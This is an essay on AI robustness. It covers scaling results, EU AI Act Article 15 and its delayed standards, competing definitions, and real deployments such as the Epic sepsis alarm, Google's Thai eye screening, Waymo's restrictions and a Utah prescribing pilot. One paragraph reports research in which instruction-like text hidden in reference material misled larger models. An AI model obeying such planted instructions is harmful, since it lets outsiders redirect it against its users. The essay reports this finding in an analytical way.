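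Many of these explanations suggest that more data or larger models should help. They do help with images, but robustness improves slowly as data and models grow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. It altered pictures with noise, geometric masks, corruptions and changes of artistic style, then counted how many each model had classified correctly before the change but got wrong after it.

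This failure rate was 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in training data, and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in model size. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the two effects overlap. At 3.2 points per tenfold increase, reducing failures from 30 to 10 per cent through data alone would take about two million times as much data. The choice of data may matter more than the amount. The best model, DINOv2, had a failure rate of 10.3 per cent, slightly lower than that of models trained on about 155 times as many pictures that were less carefully selected. None of the changes tested were attacks designed for a particular model, so the study is evidence about robustness to unfamiliar conditions, not about the worst case.

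For language models, the benefit depends on the change. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split words into unusual pieces before giving them to the models. *FLUKE* (2025) modified school mathematics problems in various ways, including changes to spelling and the use of negation. The table shows how much the models' performance suffered:

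| Change | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual word pieces, question answering | 14.7% (4 billion parameters) | 10.8% (14 billion) |
| Unusual word pieces, mathematics | 21.1% (4 billion) | 16.2% (14 billion) |
| Spelling | 10% (8 billion) | 2% (405 billion) |
| Negation | 22% (8 billion) | 18% (405 billion) |

Using a model about 50 times as large removed most of the sensitivity to spelling but hardly reduced the sensitivity to negation. The model in between, with 70 billion parameters, did about as well as the largest one on both.

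The best recent evidence that scale helps comes from agents. In one test in *CAVEAT* (2026), an agent must find the best purchase in an online shop that steers it towards other products. With little reasoning, GPT-5 never made the best purchase, GPT-5.5 made it 11.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7 per cent. When GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned at length, its rate rose to 90.0 per cent. That is a large improvement in a few model generations, and the strongest models of late 2026 are newer than these. But the models still did better on the same decisions when the shop didn't steer them, and GPT-5.5's rate levelled off at about 50 per cent as it reasoned more.

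Greater size can also make a model less robust. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) placed text that resembled instructions inside reference material and found that it could distract larger models more easily. A model that is better at following instructions may also follow ones it should ignore. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models made worse forecasts when a growth trend suddenly broke, because they were more confident the growth would continue. The effect appeared when the researchers scored the whole range of predicted values, but not when they scored only whether a value would pass a threshold.

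Robustness is hardest to achieve against attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested attacks on three versions of a model that scores the quality of text, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and found that the 3-billion-parameter version was generally the most robust. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that search programs' robustness to attacks improved predictably with size only when the programs had been trained against attacks.

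*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) proves, for a simplified kind of language model, that robustness to altered examples in a prompt grows with the model's capacity. Tests on 21 real models were broadly consistent with this, but models with less than 70 per cent standard accuracy on the task had almost no robustness regardless of size, and very deep models gained little from their extra layers.

These results suggest that scale helps most when a model fails because it lacks a skill, such as reading misspelled words. Scale helps less, or does harm, when a change to the input exploits something larger models do more readily, such as following instructions. The earlier evidence is also mixed. The best vision model beat people on LAION-C's strange distortions, but stray symbols still lowered strong language models' scores in Brittlebench, and agents' accuracy has improved more than their consistency.

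The claim that scale alone will be enough is unproven, and the best available forecast for attacks on images suggests otherwise. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded from their scaling formula that substantial progress would need better training algorithms and network designs. Attackers' resources can grow too. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research on language models in which extra computation helped attackers more than defenders when model size was fixed, although larger models benefited more from computation spent on defense.

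## Robustness in law and technical standards

European Union law will soon require the makers of some AI systems to make them robust. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. These systems include AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, university admissions and law enforcement. The X-ray program would count as high-risk because it is a medical device.

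### What Article 15 requires

The rules on robustness are in Article 15 of the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text. The provider, which is the company that puts the system on the market, must design it to:

- achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle
- be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for instance by having a backup
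- limit the risk, if it continues to learn after its release, that its own biased outputs influence its later inputs
- withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour, including with adversarial examples.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act never defines robustness. They infer from Article 15 that robustness covers accidental causes of failure, while cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks. This roughly matches the distinction between natural and adversarial robustness, but one of the Act's recitals (non-binding introductory passages that explain the law) treats resistance to attacks as part of technical robustness.

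The X-ray program's accuracy falls from 92 to 79 per cent on scanner C, but Article 15 doesn't specify which scanners the provider must test, whether accuracy is the right measure or how large a drop is acceptable. According to *Recital 74*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the appropriate level of robustness depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If rival programs lose only 3 points on scanner C, a loss of 13 is hard to defend. If they all lose 13, the provider can argue that nobody knows how to do better.

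"As resilient as possible" could be a stricter requirement than "appropriate". An accuracy of 88 per cent on scanner B may be appropriate for the program's purpose, but if more training images would raise it to 90, the program isn't yet as resilient as possible.

Nolte and colleagues also note that the Act regulates whole systems, while researchers mostly test models. This can help providers, because they can make a system more robust without improving its model. For example, the software could recognise images from scanner C and send them to a radiologist, so that the system no longer relies on the model for those images. Article 15 explicitly allows backups. The same software would be less robust in a hospital with no radiologist on duty at night.

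The rule on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn, but a bank's risk model can push up defaults even if the bank never retrains it.

### Late standards and new dates

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission checks them against the law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that meets an approved standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that doubts its compliance must prove that it does not comply. Providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways, but without this presumption.

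The request dates from May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes these measures as temporary.

The delay was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the new dates. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by 2 August 2028.

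Designs on the market before these dates are exempt until they change significantly. If a company sells the first copy of its X-ray program in July 2028, it can keep selling the same design without meeting Article 15. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The standard on robustness is further behind than some of the others. Robustness was originally covered in a draft called prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness". A comment period on that draft ended on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's record, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*. By July, prEN 18229-2 had become a standard on transparency, according to a Luxembourg data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Robustness is now Part 5 of the series. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as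 the start of work on Part 5 and lists no draft. That leaves 16 months before Article 15 first applies, although the committee can presumably reuse parts of the old text.

A different draft standard, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page. Separate tests make sense because systems often have robustness to accidents without robustness to attacks, or the reverse. But a provider who works through the two standards one at a time could undo earlier gains, since Moayeri and colleagues found that training against some attacks can make an image classifier rely more on backgrounds.

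### "Under any circumstances"

International standards already define robustness. Wang and colleagues compared several of them in their survey of image recognition, working partly from drafts. The United States has no equivalent of Article 15, but its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework uses a definition of robustness from another ISO/IEC document.

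| Document | What robustness is | Which circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, on terminology | ability to maintain the level of performance | any |
| ISO/IEC 25059, on software quality | degree to which a system can maintain it | any, with examples such as biased or invalid data |
| ISO/IEC 24029-1, on neural networks | as in 22989 | any, but mainly changes in the input data |
| NIST framework | ability to maintain the level of performance | "a variety" |

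No working system meets the first definition if "any circumstances" is taken literally. The X-ray program can't be right for 92 per cent of patients if the scanner produces black pictures, because those pictures contain no information about anyone's lungs. Even the useless program that labels everyone "healthy" fails, because its accuracy drops to 60 per cent when an outbreak raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 40 per cent. A program that ignored the X-ray and tossed a fair coin would do better by this definition, since it would be right about half the time on any scanner and in any outbreak, but it too would stop working in a power cut.

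An assessor therefore has to add limits that the definition doesn't contain. Two assessors who choose different scanners could reach opposite verdicts on the X-ray program while citing the same standard.

ISO/IEC 25059 defines robustness as a "degree" rather than an "ability", which allows a system to be partly robust. This is an improvement, but the assessor still has to decide which circumstances to measure it across. A program that copes with nine circumstances out of ten could get a different score if someone split "bad weather" into rain, snow and fog. The standard's examples name kinds of change but do not specify how severe they may be.

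NIST's wording, by contrast, is too weak. Two scanners already count as "a variety", so almost any system could qualify. However, NIST also says in its framework that a system in an unexpected setting should minimise harm to people. This suggests a more achievable reading of "any circumstances", in which the system either does its job or fails safely. The X-ray program could reject a black picture and request another. The assessor would still need to limit how often it may do so, because a program that rejected every picture would never make a wrong diagnosis but would be useless.

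The standards also differ on how robustness relates to reliability. Wang and colleagues report that ISO/IEC 25059 treats robustness as part of reliability, while ISO/IEC 22989 treats reliability as part of robustness. A provider who claims that a system is robust because it is reliable, or the reverse, should therefore state which standard the claim follows.

### Letting the context choose the test

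Tamponi and colleagues would start from two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", which correspond to the target and the modifier in the general definition. They argue that three factors should settle the answers:

- The use case determines which changes are likely and which errors matter most. A filter that selects videos for children should let through as few harmful ones as possible, even if it also blocks some good ones.
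- The data determine what form a change can take. Images can become blurred, while text can contain typing errors.
- The model determines which weaknesses to look for. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a neural network, improves accuracy but makes some networks easier to attack.

To show how much these factors matter, they compare two published studies of programs that detect disease in medical images:

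| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | slides of stained tissue | chest X-rays |
| Model | convolutional network | convolutional network |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | a hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Test data | University of Aachen, Germany | the same hospital, and a US collection |
| Change tested | six kinds of attack, each at three strengths | move from Chinese to US patients |
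| Main measure | AUROC before and after | AUROC before and after |

AUROC is the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect program. Both studies measured the same target in the same way, on the same general type of model, but their tests had almost nothing in common. Tamponi and colleagues explain that attacks are a plausible risk in laboratories that work with digital slides, while a chest X-ray program is more likely to be used on a different population.

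The two teams chose different tests, but the comparison doesn't show that the context required them to. It illustrates at least as well how arbitrary the choice of test can be. Someone could tamper with a chest X-ray too, and a kidney cancer program will also be used at new hospitals. The kidney study did use images from a new source, but it measured robustness only by comparing results before and after the attacks. In the tuberculosis test, the Shenzhen images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the US images showed features associated with it, so a lower AUROC could be due to the different labels as well as the different patients.

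Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. A general standard would set out common terms and principles, and a standard for each sector would list the changes relevant to that sector, with their causes and remedies. The standards organisations would also run a shared repository of tests, benchmarks and sandboxes, which are test environments supervised by national authorities. Providers could suggest new methods for the repository and report how existing ones had worked.

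The sector lists are the most useful part of this proposal. If a standard for chest X-rays required tests on every type of scanner a customer uses, a provider couldn't leave out scanner C. The repository could keep methods up to date, but providers have an incentive to recommend only the tests their own products pass, so somebody independent would have to review the entries.

### What the Spanish guideline tells providers to do

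Spain's agency for supervising AI has tried to turn Article 15 into practical steps. The robustness guideline from AESIA (2025) isn't binding, and grew out of a Spanish pilot sandbox. It advises providers to:

- choose robustness measures that suit the system's purpose, and document a minimum value for each
- test the system on small variations of real cases and across its whole range of expected inputs, including foreseeable misuse
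- give the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, a dashboard that shows these measures
- have the system alert a person when a measure falls below its minimum, and stop in a controlled way if it can't work safely
- correct any loss of robustness or, if that is impossible, update the documentation and notify deployers.

Deployers have duties too. A hospital would have to train its staff to read the dashboard and report problems to the provider.

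One worked example concerns a program that flags false reports. The worst error is to label a true report as false, because the report may then not be handled properly. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5 per cent of the words in each with random words from a large Spanish word list, and studies how the program's answers change.

This procedure is concrete, but it is a weak test. It replaces ten words in a 200-word report, and if one of them is "not", the report may mean the opposite. The example includes no check on meaning, so a changed answer could be a correct response to a changed report. It also sets no limit on how many answers may change. It would be more informative to have people reword the reports and to check that the facts stay the same.

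AESIA also asks providers to verify "global" robustness, a guarantee that holds for every possible input within a stated range. Neither exact proofs nor randomised smoothing can currently provide this for a large network, and Hornischer's theorem rules out a fixed safety margin around every input where one class gradually becomes another. Large-scale testing on small variations, which AESIA also recommends, is the realistic option.

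The guideline lists the forthcoming main standard for robustness as prEN 18229-2. That number now belongs to the standard on transparency, and the robustness standard is now Part 5.

### General or specific rules

General rules allow one law to cover an X-ray program, an exam marker and a hiring tool. They also allow providers to use better tests without a change in the law. If legislators had written ImageNet-C into law in 2019, providers would now be demonstrating their systems' robustness with corruptions that are common in training data. A law that specified the attacks researchers used before AutoAttack would also be outdated.

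Critics usually object that general rules let providers pick convenient tests, and Tamponi and colleagues warn that this could lead to superficial compliance. The Act offers some protection because providers must also identify foreseeable risks and document how they manage them. An authority could therefore ask why the tests left out scanner C, but it doesn't yet have the robustness standard it needs to judge the answer.

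A report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre calls for a small number of general requirements that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses, according to Tamponi and colleagues, who consider this hardly feasible. It seems feasible for testing procedures, but not for thresholds. A general standard could require every provider to state the target, the changes and the tolerance before testing, and to publish all the results afterwards. The same rule would work for kidney slides and chest X-rays, and would expose a provider who excluded a scanner after a bad result. A sector-specific standard would still have to set the acceptable drop in performance.

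Another objection is that people have to pay to read the standards. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access, and that researchers often use other definitions as a result. DIN charges from €90.50 for the draft on logging, the first part of the series that will include robustness. That is trivial for a company that makes medical devices, and sales help to fund the organisations that write the standards. The price is a bigger obstacle for a small developer who needs a dozen standards, or for a patient who wants to know which tests a "robust" X-ray program has passed. A free summary of the required tests and limits would meet most of the patient's needs, even if the full standards stayed behind a paywall.

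## Whether lack of robustness holds back adoption

Besides legal duties, companies have a commercial reason to make their AI systems robust, since customers may refuse to rely on a system that fails when conditions change. Several research groups had reported medical imaging programs that matched radiologists, but few hospitals were using them. In *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 3*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng calls robustness "a major impediment" to their use. A program trained on images from a leading hospital may miss diseases in images from older machines at another hospital, while a human radiologist could still diagnose well there.

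As a general argument, the claim has four steps:

1. The conditions in which people use an AI system differ from those in which its developers tested it.
2. The system performs worse under the new conditions.
3. Organisations can't easily predict or detect the drop.
4. The resulting errors, legal claims or checking costs keep organisations from relying on the system.

Conditions in use nearly always differ in some way from those in training. Ng mentions a speech recogniser, trained mostly on adult voices, that got worse when its users became younger, and a factory inspection system that got worse when the factory changed its lighting. It is harder to say how large such drops usually are and whether they deter customers. Much of the evidence comes from medicine.

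### Drops in performance at new hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. A program trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital had an AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect program) of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

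The starting score was inflated, so the program lost less skill than the drop suggests. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861. Another network could identify the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so the pneumonia program could easily have used this shortcut. When tested on each hospital's X-rays separately, it scored only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. It therefore did about as well in Indiana as at its own hospitals, although the Indiana score is uncertain because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

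Programs trained at a single hospital give better evidence of a real loss in performance. On Mount Sinai's X-rays, the program trained there scored 0.802 and the one trained at NIH scored 0.695. On NIH's X-rays, the program trained there scored 0.750 and the one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.717. The outside program did worse than the local one in both cases, but the gap was about three times as large on Mount Sinai's X-rays.

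Newer results also vary. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies of programs that read CT or MRI scans and found a median AUROC drop of about 0.03 on outside data. It also cites an earlier review in which 81 per cent of 86 algorithms did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), the average drop was 0.12.

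A small drop in one measure can hide a large drop in another. The review by Suleman and colleagues includes a program that looks for broken bones in the neck. When researchers tested it on older patients, it still found about 85 per cent of fractures, but the share of patients without fractures whom it correctly cleared fell from 94 to 70 per cent. If 950 of every 1,000 patients had no fracture, false alarms would rise from 57 to 285.

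### How predictable the drops are

A buyer who knows the average drop may still have little idea how well a program will perform at a particular hospital. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) pools 29 studies of programs that diagnose lupus, an autoimmune disease. On average, the programs found 92 per cent of patients with lupus in studies without an independent test and 90 per cent in the nine studies that had one. But the 95 per cent prediction interval for the share they would find in another independent test runs from 32 to 99 per cent.

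The type of data a program uses gives some indication of how well it will work at new sites. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists several programs that used brain scans or recordings of brain activity and lost little or no accuracy at new sites. Programs that analysed voices lost more. One fell from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.78 on new groups of speakers.

Published studies often don't measure the drop. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found that only 18.8 per cent of the studies it covered tested a program on outside data, and none tested robustness to noise or to a shift in the data. The review adds that teams with better methods may be more willing to try an outside test, in which case the published figures would understate the true drop.

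A hospital can often detect a large drop in performance by testing a program on its own patients. If the program finds 90 of 100 people known to have the disease, its true detection rate is probably between about 83 and 94 per cent, which rules out a rate near 32 per cent. But 100 confirmed cases can be hard to find. If the disease affects 1 per cent of patients, the hospital would need about 10,000 patients to find that many.

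### A sepsis alarm that spread despite poor results

Poor performance doesn't always prevent adoption. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a program to warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 27,697 patients and found an AUROC of 0.63, far below the developer's own figure. The program caught 33 per cent of cases, and 12 per cent of its alarms were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026).

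Part of the gap came from a change in the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which one of the researchers calls imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. But results also varied widely between outside tests, from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

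Many hospitals kept using the program anyway. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the critical study. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version.

This case exposes a weakness in the argument, because a hospital can't be put off by a drop in performance that it can't detect. Only the fear of an undetected drop could put it off, and many hospitals don't seem to have had that fear. Wong and colleagues write that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Hidden failures can therefore lead to too much use of a system as well as too little.

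The second version can be tuned to each hospital's past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems that had done this, and it scored between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. To catch 60 per cent of cases, however, one system had to sound the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a hospital could not simply copy another's setting.

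Checking alerts takes considerable staff time. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis in the next 12 hours. If a nurse spent five minutes on each alert, each correct warning would require roughly two to three hours of work. Better robustness would remove only some of this work, because even a good program raises many false alarms for a condition as rare as sepsis.

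### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In Thailand, the clearest problem with Google's eye-screening program was that it sometimes gave no answer, rather than a wrong one. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients with diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photographs to a specialist, who could take ten weeks to reply. Google's program could return a result within ten minutes and was more than 90 per cent accurate in the laboratory. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used it at 11 clinics.

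The program rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality pictures and designed it to reject unclear ones, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose pictures it rejected had to see a specialist on another day. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said that only ten patients were screened in the first two hours.

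The program may have been robust to poor light if the measure is accuracy on the images it accepted, but it wasn't if the measure is the share of patients who got an answer. A more robust model would have rejected fewer images, but it would have been just as slow over a bad connection.

The project continued despite these problems. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at nine Thai sites in which a program of this kind was 94.7 per cent accurate for sight-threatening disease, compared with 93.5 per cent for specialists. The trial left out patients whose eyes could not be photographed, so these figures don't include the hardest cases. HIT Consultant later reported that Google's model had supported more than 600,000 screenings and that Google was licensing it to partners in India and Thailand.

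Poor pictures are also a problem in richer countries. MDedge describes a US study in which 42.5 per cent of retinal photographs from primary care were too poor to grade, compared with 14.5 per cent from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. Training the assistants might therefore help as much as improving the software.

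### Where driverless taxis can go

Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, has grown quickly, although a lack of robustness should matter more for a driverless taxi than for a sepsis alarm, because nobody is at the wheel to correct the taxi's mistakes. In September 2026 Electrek reported that Waymo had started commercial service in seven new cities since March 2025, covered more than 1,400 square miles and was aiming for a million paid rides a week by the end of the year.

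Waymo expands in stages, first with trials on closed courses, then with phased tests on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also gradually expands the types of weather its cars drive in. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that the company was still working on snow.

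A year later Waymo opened in Denver, which gets about 56 inches of snow a year. Nashville, the coldest city Waymo had served until then, gets less than five. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* notes that the company did not say whether the cars would drive in snow. Waymo designs its cars to stop safely when conditions become too bad.

Engineers call the conditions in which an automated vehicle may drive its operational design domain. It plays the same role as the domain in the general definition of robustness. A company that can't make its cars robust to snow can leave snow out of the domain and still sell rides on every other day. In November 2026, several conditions dropped out of Waymo's domain within two weeks:

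| Date | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Three cars had entered a construction zone on a freeway, and another had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic | California banned Waymo from freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets |
| 18 November | Cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco | Waymo temporarily stopped service in the city |
| 23 November | Forecasters expected storms and very high tides | Waymo stopped service in the Bay Area in advance |

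*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports the stop on 18 November, and *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reports the one on 23 November. Waymo said the freeway incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

Both weaknesses were already known. Quartz (2026) had reported in July that several Waymo cars had driven onto flooded roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections, and the November ban was the second halt to freeway rides in the state that year, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company and the regulator had both detected these failures, so the difficulty was in fixing them.

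The ban also shows why a weakness can have wider consequences in a fleet of automated cars than among the same number of human drivers. If a person drives into a construction zone, the police can fine only that driver. Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so a fault in one is probably present in many others, and the state restricted them all.

These restrictions are good evidence that weak robustness limits adoption, but only on particular roads and in particular weather. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (other reports count 15 cities), and it kept its service on city streets after the ban. Its growth also depends on permits and the supply of cars. Electrek reports that California approved service across 18 counties in August, and that the new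 fleets in Denver and San Diego would take months to reach full size.

### What success rate a factory needs

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. Whether that rate is good enough depends on what happens after a failure.

Suppose a robot packs 120 parts an hour. At a 96 per cent success rate, it fails about five times an hour. If a worker notices each failure and needs two minutes to fix it, the robot takes up about ten minutes of the worker's time per hour, so one worker could look after six robots. At 99 per cent, one worker could look after 25.

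The requirement is much stricter if nobody checks the result. If a box holds 20 parts, a robot that succeeds with 96 per cent of parts packs only 44 per cent of boxes without a mistake. To get 99 per cent of boxes right, it would have to succeed with 99.95 per cent of parts, and so fail about one-eightieth as often.

The trial was a proof of concept, and the 96 per cent applies only to the conditions tested. Even a robot that succeeds 99.95 per cent of the time in one corner of the factory might need a worker nearby whenever the lighting or the shape of a part changes.

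### What users complain about

More than a billion people use AI, so weak robustness hasn't prevented mass use. But users do notice the errors. Rabanser and colleagues cite a global study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. The study was done by Anthropic, which sells AI models, including Claude, but has no obvious reason to exaggerate this complaint.

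The study is weak evidence that a lack of robustness holds back adoption. Its category of unreliability covers invented facts, other inaccuracies and the work of checking answers, so it includes ordinary errors that occur whether or not conditions change. People can also use a system heavily despite their concerns about it.

A better survey would ask organisations why they had rejected or abandoned an AI system, and would separate failures under new conditions from ordinary errors, high prices, a shortage of skilled staff, and difficulty connecting the system to existing software. An organisation might give "reliability" as its reason even if the real reason was that its lawyers were worried about who would pay for a mistake.

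An AI system can perform worse with real users than it did in testing. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes research in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95 per cent accuracy in the laboratory. When volunteers asked for help in their own words, the results were worse than those from a Google search. A hospital that read only the laboratory figure would expect far too much, but people can start using a chatbot without seeing any accuracy figure.

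### Human review as a substitute for robustness

People can often use an unreliable system safely by checking its work. Suppose a task takes a person 30 minutes, and checking an AI system's answer takes 10. If the answer is wrong, the person does the task from scratch. A mistake that nobody catches costs five hours to put right later. Assuming that people make no mistakes themselves, the average cost per task in minutes is:

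| AI error rate | Person alone | AI with review | AI without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 10.3 | 3 |
| 10% | 30 | 13 | 30 |
| 30% | 30 | 19 | 90 |

If a change in conditions raises the error rate from 1 to 10 per cent, the time needed with review rises by less than three minutes, and the system still saves more than half the person's time. Without review, the same change eliminates the saving. This supports a narrower claim than Ng's, namely that weak robustness limits unsupervised use much more than use in general.

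AI coding assistants fit this pattern, because programmers can read and test code before they use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Reversals are only a rough measure of errors, since a fault can go unnoticed for years.

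The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. At a 30 per cent error rate, if they miss one mistake in five, the total time with review rises from 19 to about 35 minutes, and the person would be better off working alone. Reviewers can also be worse than the system they check. In the Thai trial, specialists read every image as a safeguard, but they detected 84.8 per cent of the patients with sight-threatening disease, while the program detected 91.4 per cent. A specialist who overruled the program could have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

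Review also removes much of the benefit in some uses. The Thai clinics needed a program because they had too few specialists, and requiring a specialist to read every image brings the shortage back. A taxi company that put a driver in every self-driving car would save nothing on wages. In these cases, a lack of robustness can hold back adoption even if review makes the system safe.

### Prescribing without a doctor in Utah

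A pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can reduce physician review in stages. Since 5 October 2026, Utah has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

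The state has also limited the system to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so a mistake should usually do less harm than one with a stronger drug. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, but a renewal repeats a decision that a doctor has made.

If physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 cases they review, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 500 cases without a mistake, the limit would be about 0.6 per cent. These figures apply only if later patients resemble the early ones. If the first 500 patients were mostly adults and the company then advertises to teenagers, the result is a distribution shift that the early reviews did not cover.

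The weekly sample is the main protection against such a shift. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent. The chance of finding at least one mistake in a week rises from 18 to 64 per cent, so the physician would probably see one within two weeks. But one mistake could easily turn up at the old rate too, so it might take a month or more to be confident that the system had become worse.

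The pilot fits the narrower claim, since Utah allows the system to work with less supervision only after people have checked it in use. But it isn't a pure test of robustness, because the first 100 reviews would also reveal ordinary incompetence, and the company needed the state's permission to prescribe without a doctor no matter how robust its system was.
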